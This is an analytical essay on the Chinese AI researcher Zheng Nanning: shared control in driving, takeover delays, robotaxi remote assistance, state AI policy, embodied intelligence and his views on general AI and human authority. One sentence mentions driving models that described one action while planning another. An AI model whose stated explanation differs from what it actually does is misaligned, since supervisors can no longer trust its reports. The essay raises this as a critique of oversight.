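The software in such a car may also have to monitor the driver. *Research and Developments of Intelligent Driving Behavior Analysis*, a 2007 review by Li, Wang and colleagues, including Zheng, covers fatigue and absent-mindedness as well as collision avoidance and lane departure. In this arrangement the machine checks what the driver does, much as the "safety net" in German breast screening checks a radiologist.

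The 2017 survey reverses these roles in its version of shared control. The machine drives when conditions are easy and returns control to the person when conditions become complex. Zheng and his co-authors thought full automation on public roads faced hard technical barriers, so the car still needed a human driver for the cases the machine could not handle.

Zheng still supported work on cars that drive themselves. He steered a National Natural Science Foundation research plan that sponsored the Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, a contest for driverless cars that began in Xi'an in 2009. His group's 2017 driving network also did not involve a human driver.

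### How the 2017 driving network worked

The survey outlines a driving network that works in three steps. Image networks build a cognitive map of the road, the system adds knowledge of traffic, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier moments, turns the sequence of maps into control commands. Chen and colleagues built a version of this network. Three of their paper's five authors, including Zheng, had also worked on the survey, so the paper is a good guide to what the group meant by the outline.

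Their car has three cameras, one for each lane it might use. For each image, a network produces just five numbers. Four of them mark where the lane's two edges would cross the top and bottom of the picture, and the fifth gives the height in the picture of the nearest obstacle. Simple geometry converts these into distances. On a flat road with a level camera, the distance to an obstacle is

O = f·H / y

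where f is the focal length in pixels, H is the height of the camera and y is how many pixels the obstacle's base lies below the horizon. The lens and image size in the paper imply an f of roughly 160. If the camera is 1.5 metres up, an obstacle 12 pixels below the horizon is 20 metres away, and an error of one pixel changes this by about two metres. At three pixels below the horizon the distance is 80 metres, but an error of one pixel could make it 120. Chen and colleagues report the errors in obstacle position only in pixels, so their results don't show how far out the car's distance estimates would be.

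The traffic knowledge consists of rules written by hand. If the route continues in the current lane and the lane is clear, the car stays. If something blocks the lane, the car moves left if there is room, otherwise right, and brakes if both sides are occupied. Traffic rules also determine its speed. The recurrent network then takes the last 20 maps as input and produces a steering angle.

Only the steering was therefore learned. Chen and colleagues describe the recurrent network as imitating the brain's motor cortex and attention, but the decision to overtake came from a few lines of if-then logic. This makes the system less humanlike than its name suggests, but easier to control. Chen and colleagues objected that networks which turn images directly into steering give people no way to direct the car or know where it is going. In their design, an engineer can read the map and the chosen manoeuvre,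 and a navigation system can change the route. Zheng's 2026 proposal for explicit intents develops the same idea much further.

People gave this system examples of driving and chose its destination. Chen and colleagues call learning from drivers "human-computer collaborative hybrid-augmented intelligence", although nobody has to be present once the learning is over. The car would therefore not count as human-in-the-loop under the survey's Definition 1.

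### What the group measured

The test car, named Challenger, was a converted Chery Tiggo with a motor on its steering column. Drivers recorded more than ten hours of traffic in varied weather and light, along with their steering and pedal use. The group labelled 43,621 images by hand. Careful drivers rarely drift out of position, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. Chen and colleagues therefore transformed the images to show the road as it would look from a badly placed car, which brought the total to 146,980.

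They compared their lane detection with an earlier method by Nan and colleagues, which they call state of the art. Zheng co-authored that method, so the group was comparing against its own work. Precision here means the share of detected lane edges that lay close enough to the hand-drawn ones.

| Conditions | Precision, new network | Precision, earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99.9% | 99.9% |
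| Moderate urban traffic | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Heavy urban traffic | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Difficult lighting | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Night | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| Rain and snow | 87.1% | 47.3% |

The new network was far better in rain and snow but clearly worse at night. It was also faster, processing about 90 images a second compared with 16 to 35. About one in eight of the edges it detected in bad weather was still wrong. It did better at finding the free space ahead, scoring between 95.6% and 99.0% in every condition on a measure that combines missed and falsely marked road.

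The group tested planning and steering only in a simulator. The simulated road had two lanes, the car travelled at about 40 km/h, and obstacles appeared between 50 and 200 metres ahead. Chen and colleagues plotted the car's path in six such situations beside that of DeepDriving, an earlier system from Princeton, and judged their own smoother and closer to an ideal curve. They gave no collision counts or success rates. Some of the driving data came from the simulator's own driver model, so part of what the network learned as human behaviour was the output of another program. The results show that the network could recognise lanes on real roads and change lanes in a simple simulation, but they do not show that it could drive in traffic. Chen and colleagues left abnormal events to future work.

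Engineers now expect much broader tests. In *PlanCiLQR*, which presents a route-planning method from Xi'an Jiaotong University and the carmaker BYD, Chen, He and colleagues complain that researchers often test traditional planners in only a few scenarios and without large standardized benchmarks. The 2017 simulation would be a fair example of such limited testing. Bench2Drive, a common benchmark today, has 220 simulated routes covering 44 kinds of situation, such as merging and giving way, according to *VECTOR-Drive* (2026). The *VECTOR-Drive* model was trained on about 3 million simulated frames.

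The main Bench2Drive score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle gets about 60 out of 100. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason, lists scores from 65.48 to 78.84 for six of them. These scores are weak evidence of how well commercial driverless cars drive, because those cars have more sensors and detailed maps, but the tests have moved well beyond two lanes and two obstacles.

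A recent study gives some support to the idea that driving software should copy people. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that researchers at Tsinghua University tracked drivers' eyes and compared their attention with that of driving algorithms. The researchers concluded that the algorithms' main weakness was in picking out what matters in a scene by its meaning. The "attention" in the 2017 network would not have helped much with this, because it selected which past moments to remember, not where in the scene to look.

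### The hand-back problem

Shared control is most demanding when the driver is least ready. She may have done nothing for an hour before the car hands her control because it can't handle the situation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants in 1983. Automation leaves operators with the tasks its designers could not automate and deprives them of the practice they need to do those tasks well.

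Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control. They asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over at 70 mph, with no emergency and no time limit. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, in which the car would have travelled about 800 metres. People respond faster in urgent situations. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds across 129 studies, many of which involved such situations.

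Drivers can take over quickly and still drive poorly. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering settled. At the speed used in the 2017 simulation, a car reaches an obstacle 50 metres ahead in 4.5 seconds. Many drivers could have their hands on the wheel by then, but few would be driving normally.

The earlier formula for the benefit of handing cases to people, d·(m_low − h_low), helps explain why this is so hard to fix. In medicine, the human error rate h_low doesn't depend much on how often the software hands over a case, as long as the doctor reads plenty of other scans. In a car, it probably rises as d falls, because a driver who is seldom needed pays less attention. Improving the machine can therefore make handovers cause more crashes than they prevent. Suppose a machine would crash in 20 of every 1,000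 situations it finds too complex. If an alert driver would crash in 5 of them, taking over prevents 15 crashes, but if an inattentive driver would crash in 25, taking over adds 5.

The car also has to recognize in time that it needs help. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. American investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before. The safety driver had been looking down at her phone. Five seconds would have been enough for an attentive driver to brake, but the system relied on the safety driver to notice the danger herself.

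In 2013 Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on highways, on condition that they stayed ready to take over. Cameras recorded some of them using their phones, putting on make-up and napping. So Google abandoned the feature and decided to build a car that would never need its passenger to drive.

### Driving with nobody at the wheel

This approach has succeeded on a scale that the survey did not anticipate. In November 2017, nine months after the survey appeared, Waymo announced tests on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. By September 2026 its driverless service covered 14 American cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Its cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*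 (2026). Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city, but Bloomberg estimates cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* add up to at least 3,600 cars.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest comparable Chinese service with recent figures available. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that it had reached 30 cities by October 2026. It drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter and had passed 390 million in total. These figures are not quite equivalent to Waymo's, because the 30 cities include places such as London where Apollo Go was still testing. But it carries paying passengers in Shenzhen and Dubai with nobody at the wheel. Baidu now trains its cars in Apollo World, an AI model that simulates roads, according to The Express Tribune's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). In 2017, Zheng's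 group similarly used its simulator to produce driving data that it could not easily collect.

The safety evidence favours self-driving cars, but its quality varies widely. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said driverless taxis were about ten times as safe as human drivers, in a speech reported in 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Li has a commercial interest in the claim, and the report gives no crash counts to support it. Waymo's researchers have published crash counts. Kusano and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses data from California's regulator. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from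 291 collisions in the previous quarter. The regulator counts any contact, however slight.

The survey was right that full automation was hard in 2017, but wrong if it meant that cars would need a driver for long. Driverless services still operate only in areas that their companies have prepared and regulators have approved. They also still use people, who now work outside the car.

A Waymo car that is uncertain how to proceed can send a remote helper a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The helper answers or suggests a path, and the car still does the driving. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter. That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles, and about 73 an hour across the state. If each took two minutes, an average of two or three helpers could handle them all, though busy hours would need more.

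This is close to the survey's loop, but the person gets only the doubtful cases that can wait, such as how to pass a badly parked lorry. A remote helper is too far away to prevent a crash in the next two seconds, so the car must handle emergencies alone and be able to stop safely. Under shared control, the person would have had to handle emergencies as well.

Remote help can fall short when many cars need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first requested confirmation, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. The waiting cars added to the traffic jams. An average of four stops per 100 rides is a poor guide to how many helpers a city needs on such a day.

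According to the survey, human answers would also teach the machine and so reduce its need for people. There was no sign of this in California between the second and third quarters of 2026, when the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Waymo was changing where its cars drove. If the newer roads were harder, the cars may have improved even though the rate stayed the same.

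People also control these services by deciding where the cars may go. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. In August, California's regulator approved its expansion into Sacramento and San Diego. The people making such decisions have time to examine the evidence, and their decisions affect thousands of cars at once but give passengers no say in how their own car handles a particular junction.

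## What he advises the Chinese state to build

For much of his career, Zheng has advised the Chinese state on which research to fund, a choice that affects machine autonomy before regulators decide where a driverless car may go. The proposals he has signed support both hybrid-augmented intelligence and machines that work with nobody present.

### From "AI 2.0" to the 2017 plan

In the mid-2010s the Chinese Academy of Engineering promoted "AI 2.0", its name for a new generation of AI that would draw on sensors, big data and the internet. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, presented the idea in 2016. His five lines of research included human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence and autonomous intelligent systems. Pan thought machines might surpass people in specialized fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years, which he saw as a reason to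 combine human and machine intelligence. He was equally keen on autonomous machinery, which he considered particularly important for Chinese manufacturing.

Pan thanked Zheng and seven other professors for discussions that had helped the work, but there is no record of what Zheng told him. Pan also wrote that people and computers could together achieve "1 + 1 > 2", shortly before Zheng's survey used the same formula. The evidence therefore doesn't justify crediting Zheng alone with either the programme's name or its slogan.

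The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, five months after the survey appeared. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the standard English version, calls it a "seminal document". Near the start of the Chinese text, the State Council lists 人机协同增强智能 ("human-machine collaborative augmented intelligence") among its priorities for AI. The last item on the list is 自主智能系统 ("autonomous intelligent systems").

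The plan's more detailed research agenda comes much closer to Zheng's wording. Under hybrid-augmented intelligence, it includes human-in-the-loop systems, machine intuition and causal models, associative memory, and the evolution of knowledge. These are the main components of his survey, so the drafters very probably drew on the survey or on Zheng himself. But the State Council also wanted hybrid-augmented intelligence to learn and think at a level close to or above human, which fits badly with the survey's claim that machines cannot completely replace people.

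The plan lists autonomous unmanned systems as a separate item, which covers drones, self-driving cars and ships, and factories without workers. A ministry could fund all of these without any of them having a human in the loop.

The plan has no named authors. Zheng can reasonably take some credit for its technical content on hybrid-augmented intelligence, but there is no good evidence that he wrote that part, chose to place unmanned systems beside it, or shaped the plan's economic and security aims.

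### Where the research money was meant to go

In December 2017 the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of China's basic research, brought 54 experts to Changsha to discuss AI and manufacturing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2018) wrote up the results in *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: review and future opportunities"). Zheng is the fifth of its 16 authors, who also include Pan.

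Wu and colleagues describe AI as shifting from "machine intelligence" to augmented intelligence that combines people and machines, and from robots to autonomous unmanned systems. They then recommend 19 topics for funding over the next five years. Six concern the brain or computing modelled on it, such as how brain regions influence one another and low-power chips that imitate neurons. Only the last of the 19 explicitly calls for research on people and machines making decisions together. The list therefore covers the brain-inspired half of Zheng's programme far more than the half that combines people and machines.

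The paper's discussion of steel, chemicals and other process industries goes further towards autonomy. Wu and colleagues describe intelligent autonomous control as running production without relying on human intervention, and they cite an article in *Science* for the view that human behaviour has become a bottleneck. They complain that factory managers rely on limited experience and often make mistakes, but they add that making a factory intelligent means more than replacing people with machines.

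The paper has 16 authors, so it is weak evidence of Zheng's own opinion about factories. But it shows that he was willing to endorse production without human intervention about 18 months after he told China Daily that AI must remain completely under human control. The two positions are compatible if people still set the factory's targets and can shut it down, though Wu and colleagues don't require that.

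Hybrid-augmented intelligence also entered the main research programme for the 2017 plan. Officials' proposed call for grant applications, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, lists it as one of five directions, again alongside autonomous intelligent systems. Yuzhu Guo's staff page at Beihang University in Beijing lists a project under this programme that began in January 2020, called "theory and methods of human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence". So the state paid for work on keeping a person in the loop, some of it outside Zheng's university.

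Zheng directs the National Key Laboratory of Human-Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence at Xi'an Jiaotong. The government introduced "national key laboratory" status in the early 2020s, when it reorganized an older network of state laboratories. Its decision to give the laboratory this status suggests that the state accepted the subject as a priority. The laboratory's name doesn't show how much of its work keeps a person in the loop.

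### The 2025 paper on embodied intelligence

Zheng's fullest recent advice to the state is *Embodied Intelligence*, a paper he submitted with Yang and three other colleagues on 10 July 2025, eleven weeks after the Politburo lecture. All five work at his institute, and he is the first and corresponding author. The Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a consultancy project on embodied intelligence and generative AI. The project number dates from 2024, so the work probably began before the lecture.

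Zheng and his co-authors argue that a machine trained on a fixed set of data performs poorly on anything outside it. They think machines that keep learning as they act should do better, with benefits that include greater autonomy in open surroundings. Zheng had not dropped the idea of hybrid-augmented intelligence, but he made his case for robots without it. The term does not appear in the body of the paper, and the 2017 survey is cited once, for the claim that conventional training works only in simple, tightly constrained settings.

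Their computing framework consists of representation learning, a world model, causal reasoning and generative AI. Suppose a warehouse worker asks a robot to bring down a box from a high shelf. Representation learning turns the raw signals from the robot's cameras and touch sensors into useful features, such as the edges of the box. The world model predicts what will happen, such as the box tipping if the robot pulls one corner. If the shelf shakes just as a lorry passes, causal reasoning helps the robot work out whether the lorry or its own grip caused the shaking. Generative AI interprets the worker's request and connects it to the scene and to a plan.

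In this framework, the person mainly states the task, and the robot then senses, decides and acts by itself. Zheng and his co-authors want the robot to predict the result of an action before carrying it out. They do not propose showing the prediction to a person for approval, though this would be a natural point to do so.

### A model that joins information, action and cognition

For the longer term, Zheng, Yang and colleagues want large models that combine three "domains": information (sensor data), cognition (reasoning and understanding) and the physical domain (action). They argue that today's language and image models stay within the information domain, so they cannot coordinate perception, thought and action in the real world. They expect a model that combines all three to help with driving and medicine, where a system must understand its surroundings, simulate the physics and then decide.

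This is a sensible research goal, but it is hard to tell what would be new about it. The paper itself describes RT-2, a 2023 Google model that takes in images and words and produces robot movements. Zheng and his co-authors give no architecture or training method for the joined model, and no test that would distinguish it from a better version of RT-2.

How the parts connect also matters for human control. Hao, Tang and Zheng Yan (2026) of Tianjin University compare several designs in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术* ("Key challenges and technologies of embodied intelligence"). (Zheng Yan is not Zheng Nanning.) In many robots, one model plans the task and another controls the movements. If the planner gives its instructions in words, some of what the cameras saw is lost. Adding pictures of the intended result makes the plan clear and easy to interpret but slows the robot. If the planner passes on only internal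 numbers, the robot is fast, but people can't easily tell what it is planning. The 2025 paper doesn't say which design to use, although the choice largely determines whether a supervisor could read the robot's plan in time to object.

### Four obstacles

Zheng, Yang and colleagues identify four main obstacles to embodied intelligence: opaque models, the demand for computing power, a shortage of data and an immature industry.

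The reasons for a large model's actions are unclear, and its behaviour is hard to predict. Zheng and his co-authors argue that this limits "controllable development" in robots that must keep acting in the physical world. They attribute the problem to the models' failure to capture how perception, knowledge and behaviour are causally related. They call causal reasoning, supported by knowledge of the world, a key precondition for robust and safe operation.

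Causal reasoning would help. A robot that has learned only that people move aside when it approaches might drive into someone who cannot move. One that understood why people move would be more likely to stop. But calling causal reasoning a precondition is too strong. Waymo's safety record suggests that careful testing, well-chosen routes and remote help can make a machine fairly safe before anyone has shown that it reasons well about causes. Causal reasoning also does not guarantee human control. A robot could understand the consequences of its actions well and still carry on after someone told it to stop. An opaque machine can also have a reliable off switch.

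Computing power is an obstacle both in training a model and in running it. Training a large model may take thousands of specialized chips, but the finished model has to run on a small computer inside the robot. Hao and colleagues report that most current models that turn images and words into movements make 3 to 15 decisions a second, while precise control needs 100 or more. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 8 cm between decisions if the model makes six a second, but only 5 mm if it makes 100.

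Robot data is scarce because developers cannot collect it from the web as they do text. Hao and colleagues estimate that the data for high-level robot planning is still 100 to 1,000 times smaller than what general models train on. They report that one well-known model, OpenVLA, almost never succeeded in kitchens that looked very different from those in its training data. This result supports Zheng's complaint about fixed data, but it does not show whether the remedy is learning through a body or training on a much larger collection of recordings.

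The remaining obstacles are commercial: high costs, wary customers and unproven business models. Zheng and his co-authors also note that standards and regulation are incomplete and that products vary in safety, but they mainly present these as problems holding the industry back.

### China's weaknesses and the proposed remedies

The paper praises Chinese technology but criticizes fairly bluntly how the state supports it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues list DeepSeek's language models, Unitree's robots, a large pool of researchers and a huge domestic market among China's strengths. Some of the praise is careless. For example, they say DeepSeek's R1 model cost about $6 million to train, but DeepSeek gave roughly that figure for the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and excluded the cost of earlier research.

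Zheng and his co-authors argue that China lacks major original work on foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many tasks), partly because funders judge basic research by how quickly it yields products. They say China's engineers make good components but have not yet combined them into systems that can do more than the components can separately. Its open-source platforms release some software and designs but leave out important data and training tools. Industrial projects get small budgets and short deadlines but are expected to produce high returns, and universities reward researchers for quick individual results even though the field needs long collaboration.

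Zheng and his co-authors want the state to strengthen its national laboratories and create a national innovation centre for embodied intelligence. They want stable, long-term funding for basic research across AI, robotics and neuroscience. They also want China to build its own open-source platform, share computing power and data, and escape what they regard as unfair terms imposed by American services such as GitHub.

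The recommendation on laboratories names national key laboratories, one of which Zheng directs. The authors declare no conflicts of interest with one another, but this does not address his interest in funding for such laboratories.

It is hard to show that the advice changed policy, because the state was already moving in the same direction. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, notes that embodied AI appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2025. It links the state's interest to a growing labour shortage, rising wages and the hope of economic and military gains. The Academy's project may have contributed to this interest, but the paper was published too late to have started it.

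### The market figures

Zheng, Yang and colleagues put China's embodied intelligence market at more than 800 billion yuan (about $110 billion) in 2024. Hao and colleagues cite an industry forecast of about 5.3 billion yuan for 2025, less than a hundredth of that. The two figures must cover different things, because a year's growth or decline can't explain such a large difference.

The footnote for the larger figure leads to an unrelated paper on how robots map their surroundings, apparently because two entries in the reference list changed places. The report named in the text has the same title as one published in September 2024 by 36Kr, a Chinese business news and research company. 36Kr's later report on the same industry, *2026年具身智能产业发展研究报告* (2026), has a similarly large total because it counts self-driving vehicles as well as robots. For 2024 it gives 383.2 billion yuan for robots and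 377.0 billion for self-driving vehicles, or 760.2 billion in all. That is slightly below the figure in Zheng's paper, perhaps because 36Kr revised an earlier estimate.

Other analysts count much less. The market research company IDC counts only industrial robots that can adapt to their surroundings, which leaves out the many that repeat a fixed program, and China Electronics News (2026) counts only humanoids.

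| Source | What it counts | Year | China, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Yang and colleagues | Embodied intelligence, scope not stated | 2024 | Over 800 |
| 36Kr | Robots and self-driving vehicles | 2024 | 760.2 |
| 36Kr | Robots and self-driving vehicles | 2025 | 915.0 |
| IDC | Adaptive industrial robots | 2025 | 5.74 |
| Hao and colleagues | Embodied intelligence, scope not stated | 2025 | 5.295 (forecast) |
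| China Electronics News | Humanoid robots | 2025 | 1.55 |

Hao and colleagues do not say what their figure covers, but its size suggests a narrow definition like IDC's. The match is only rough, because IDC's figure for industry alone is larger than their figure for the whole market.

Zheng and his co-authors treat driverless cars and drones as embodied intelligence, so a broad definition is defensible, but they should have stated it. Most of the 800 billion yuan apparently comes from more established products, so the total is a poor measure of demand for the adaptive robots they want the state to support.

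They were also wrong to expect the world market for humanoid robots to exceed $50 billion in 2025. China Electronics News puts that year's market at 2.88 billion yuan, or about $400 million, from sales of roughly 17,000 robots.

### How much of the advice concerns human control

Zheng, Yang and colleagues say little about control beyond their discussion of opacity. They expect combining large models with embodied intelligence to make robots easier to interpret and control, and also describe it as one route to general AI. Yet they say the same large models make robots opaque. The driving models that described one action and planned another show why a robot's verbal explanation is not enough to supervise it, even if it may make supervision seem easier.

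Value alignment appears in only one clause, in a passage on how large models acquire new abilities, as a way to make what the models generate comply with ethical norms. That would cover an offensive sentence from a robot, but not necessarily a dangerous movement. Zheng's 2026 review is much more demanding because it includes a value layer that can block a robot's intended actions.

By contrast, about a third of the main text is about China's position and how to improve it. Even the word 可控 ("controllable") changes meaning with the topic. In the passage on opacity, it refers to whether people can keep a robot's behaviour within bounds. The recommendations use it in the phrase 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), which means that China should not depend on foreign technology, a standard that a robot could meet even if nobody could stop it.

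Official policy is similarly ambiguous. In its "AI+" policy of August 2025, the State Council called for an economy and society of 人机协同, or "human-machine collaboration". The policy aims for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Collaboration in this sense describes how widely people use AI, so the country could meet these targets even if no user could change the systems' decisions.

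The Academy commissioned the 2025 paper as a development strategy, so its emphasis on industry is weak evidence that Zheng cares little about control. It is better evidence of what he asked the state to do. He and his co-authors complain that China has no unified safety standards for embodied intelligence, but none of their three recommendations includes such a standard, for example a rule that every robot must obey an order to stop.

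## What he has said about general AI, from 2016 to 2026

Zheng's clearest recent statement about general AI is in the 2025 strategy paper in which he and his colleagues asked the state to support adaptive robots. They describe combining generative AI with embodied intelligence as "one of the effective paths" towards general AI, which suggests that he thinks it is possible. Yet in the 2017 survey, he and other co-authors wrote that machines, however intelligent they become, cannot completely replace people. He may have changed his mind since then, or he may hold both views, since a machine could match every human ability and still have no right to decide what people should want.

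### The record in order of date

| Date | Statement | How it reached the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI must remain completely under human control | His own words, in an English-language newspaper interview |
| 2016 or earlier, to 2021 | The field faces three challenges, ending with machine self-awareness | ChinaTalk's summary and translation |
| February 2017 | Machines cannot completely replace people | Survey with eight co-authors |
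| 2023 | Talk on machine behaviour and embodied intelligence | Slides, which ChinaTalk describes briefly |
| July 2025 | Generative AI joined with embodied intelligence is one effective path to general AI | Paper with four co-authors |
| July 2026 | Mainstream AI is narrow and does not understand the world as a person does | A reporter's account of a lecture |
| August 2026 | People should be the final arbiters of value judgements | His own words, in a review he wrote alone |

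The three challenges are the best evidence of what Zheng thought AI lacked. According to ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor, he wanted machines to learn without teachers, to perceive and understand the world as people do, and to have "self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situations and behaviors". The English is the contributor's translation, but Zheng apparently repeated the list for at least five years, so it was probably not a passing remark.

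This standard is more demanding than the usual definition of general AI, which concerns the range of tasks a system can handle. A program that could do all the intellectual work of an accountant, a chemist and a novelist without feeling anything would be a general AI by the usual definition, but it would fail Zheng's last challenge. Zheng and someone who expects general AI within a few years might therefore agree about what machines will soon be able to do.

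In the 2017 survey, Zheng and his co-authors wrote that the long-term goal of AI was to make machines learn and think like human beings. They admired AlphaGo's feel for Go but saw a wide gap between it and general AI. They thought machines could not completely replace people because human life is uncertain and vulnerable and the problems people face are open-ended. Go, by contrast, has fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear winner, so AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol was weak evidence about how machines would handle such problems.

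By 2023 Zheng was linking intelligence more closely to the body. ChinaTalk's contributor says that Zheng's talk that year, "Machine Behavior and Embodied Intelligence", covered machine perception, robustness and coordination between people and AI. The contributor also says Zheng promoted "intuitive intelligence", meaning AI that copes with an uncertain physical world by understanding what things mean. This suggests that he carried the survey's ideas about intuition into his work on robots well before the Politburo lecture.

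In the 2025 paper, Zheng and his new co-authors describe the goal of AI as making machines "think and act" like humans, whereas the wording in the survey was "learn and think". They argue that the intelligence of all living things depends on interaction between their bodies and their surroundings, and that body and mind evolve together. They conclude that the standard way of training a large model, on a huge fixed collection of data and then on a smaller set of corrected examples, cannot produce an advanced intelligence that keeps developing on its own.

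The argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Computers play chess well without bodies, though every good player before them had one, so the way intelligence arose in animals doesn't settle how engineers can produce it. Zheng and his co-authors are more convincing when they say that a robot can learn from the results of its own actions. A robot that doesn't recognize a tool can pick it up and turn it over, which a program given only a single photograph can't do.

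They are also more cautious in Chinese than in English. The Chinese abstract calls embodied intelligence one of the key paths to AI's goal (关键路径之一), but the English abstract calls it "a dominant way" to get there. A reader of only the English version might think Zheng had ruled out most alternatives.

Zheng and his co-authors rate large models much more highly in the paper than that conclusion suggests. They say that such models have leapt from fitting data to logical reasoning, and that the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 emerged through deep learning alone. They expect robots to get basic common sense from large models trained in virtual environments, and they credit world models with a strong understanding of physical laws.

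A year later, in his Shanghai lecture, Zheng was more sceptical about what AI understands. The two positions are compatible if a machine can predict how a glass will fall without knowing what it is like to drop one. But he gave the lecture alone and wrote the paper with four others, so the more sceptical view is probably closer to his own.

### No date, and no known position on superintelligence

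In the 2025 paper, Zheng and his co-authors neither say when they expect general AI nor discuss superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). No public statement by Zheng on either subject has been found from before or after the Politburo lecture, although a remark in a Chinese speech could easily have been missed. Pan Yunhe, by contrast, gave an estimate of 60 years.

Chinese scientists can discuss superintelligence in public. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) prints excerpts from an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explains to a commentator from People's Daily, the party's newspaper, why safety should be the top priority. The interview followed an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence. A general ban on discussing the subject therefore probably doesn't explain Zheng's silence. He may think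 the question premature, or he may prefer to avoid it after giving a lecture to the country's leaders, but his silence is poor evidence for either explanation.

His known warnings are more general. ChinaTalk's contributor reports, without giving a date, that Zheng has called AI a double-edged sword and said that technology has been used to "stymie societal development and even cause disasters for humanity". He also wanted philosophers, lawyers and scholars of the humanities to help deal with the risks. He seems to be warning mainly about what people do with technology. His 2016 demand for complete human control is better evidence that he worried about machines acting against people's wishes.

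The word "risk" has a different meaning in the 2025 paper. Its section on the risks facing China is about weaknesses that could leave the country behind its competitors. The danger of a robot behaving unpredictably appears elsewhere, among the technical obstacles.

According to ChinaTalk's contributor, Zheng has also asked scientists not to make unrealistic projections, play down progress, or change the test each time a machine succeeds. His own record is fairly good by this standard. When he said in 2026 that AI did not understand the world as people do, he was applying a test he had already named by 2016. But he has not said what a machine would have to do to pass it, so if a critic accused him of changing the test, he would have no agreed measurement to cite in response.

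### Who decides what is good

The survey's claim that machines cannot completely replace people combines several arguments, which need different evidence. One argument is that machines exist to serve people, so people remain the final judges of value.

This argument is about authority, and better machines would not refute it. Someone who hires an architect may know nothing about building, but she still decides whether she wants a house with a garden or a flat near the station. Even if the architect is good enough to predict her choice, he has no right to sign the contract for her.

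"Cannot" is therefore misleading here. People could hand such decisions to machines, through laziness or because a government told them to. The argument supports a rule against doing so but does not show that it is impossible. Read this way, the survey's claim is close to what Zheng told China Daily in 2016.

The argument also justifies less human participation than the survey's loop involves. The owners of a company may set its aims once a year and leave everything else to managers. People could treat machines this way and remain the final judges of value, at least on paper. Whether they kept any real authority would depend on how well they understood what the machines had done and whether they could still change course. The survey's definition of a human-in-the-loop system leaves open whose values count when people disagree.

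### Starting a car in a closed garage

Zheng and his co-authors also argue that no formal model can list everything an action depends on (the qualification problem) or everything it causes (the ramification problem). Both problems come from early attempts to make computers reason by logic.

Suppose a programmer wants a machine to know when turning the key will start a car. She might write

engine runs ← key turned ∧ fuel in tank ∧ battery charged

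where ∧ means "and". This is wrong if something is blocking the exhaust. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the example of a potato in the tailpipe. The programmer can add "exhaust clear", but a thief may have taken the engine, or a rat may have chewed through a cable. However many conditions she adds, someone can think of another. This is the qualification problem.

The ramification problem is the difficulty of specifying an action's indirect effects. Turning the key starts the engine. If the garage door is closed, the garage also fills with exhaust fumes. If there is a gap in the ceiling, carbon monoxide may reach a bedroom upstairs and may kill someone asleep there. The effects depend on the surroundings, and only 30 relevant yes-or-no facts give 2³⁰ possible situations, or more than a billion, so nobody can write out the results for each one.

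Logicians found ways to manage both problems. McCarthy proposed in 1980 that a program should assume things are normal unless it has evidence that they aren't:

engine runs ← key turned ∧ not abnormal

A programmer can write general laws for working out the consequences, such as "a running engine fills a closed room with fumes", and let the program combine them, so it doesn't need a separate rule for every situation. But the program will still be wrong if it fails to detect something abnormal or if the programmer left out a law.

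People have the same limitation. Drivers assume that things are normal, much as McCarthy's program does, and don't inspect the exhaust before every journey. People have died because someone left an engine running in a garage. So the fact that no list can be complete doesn't show that a person should make the decision.

A person may have different blind spots from a program. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous exceptions, the program misses 10 and the person misses 20. If their oversights are unrelated, only about 2 will get past both. If the person misses everything the program misses, her check adds nothing. This is a good argument for a second opinion, though a second program with different blind spots could also provide one.

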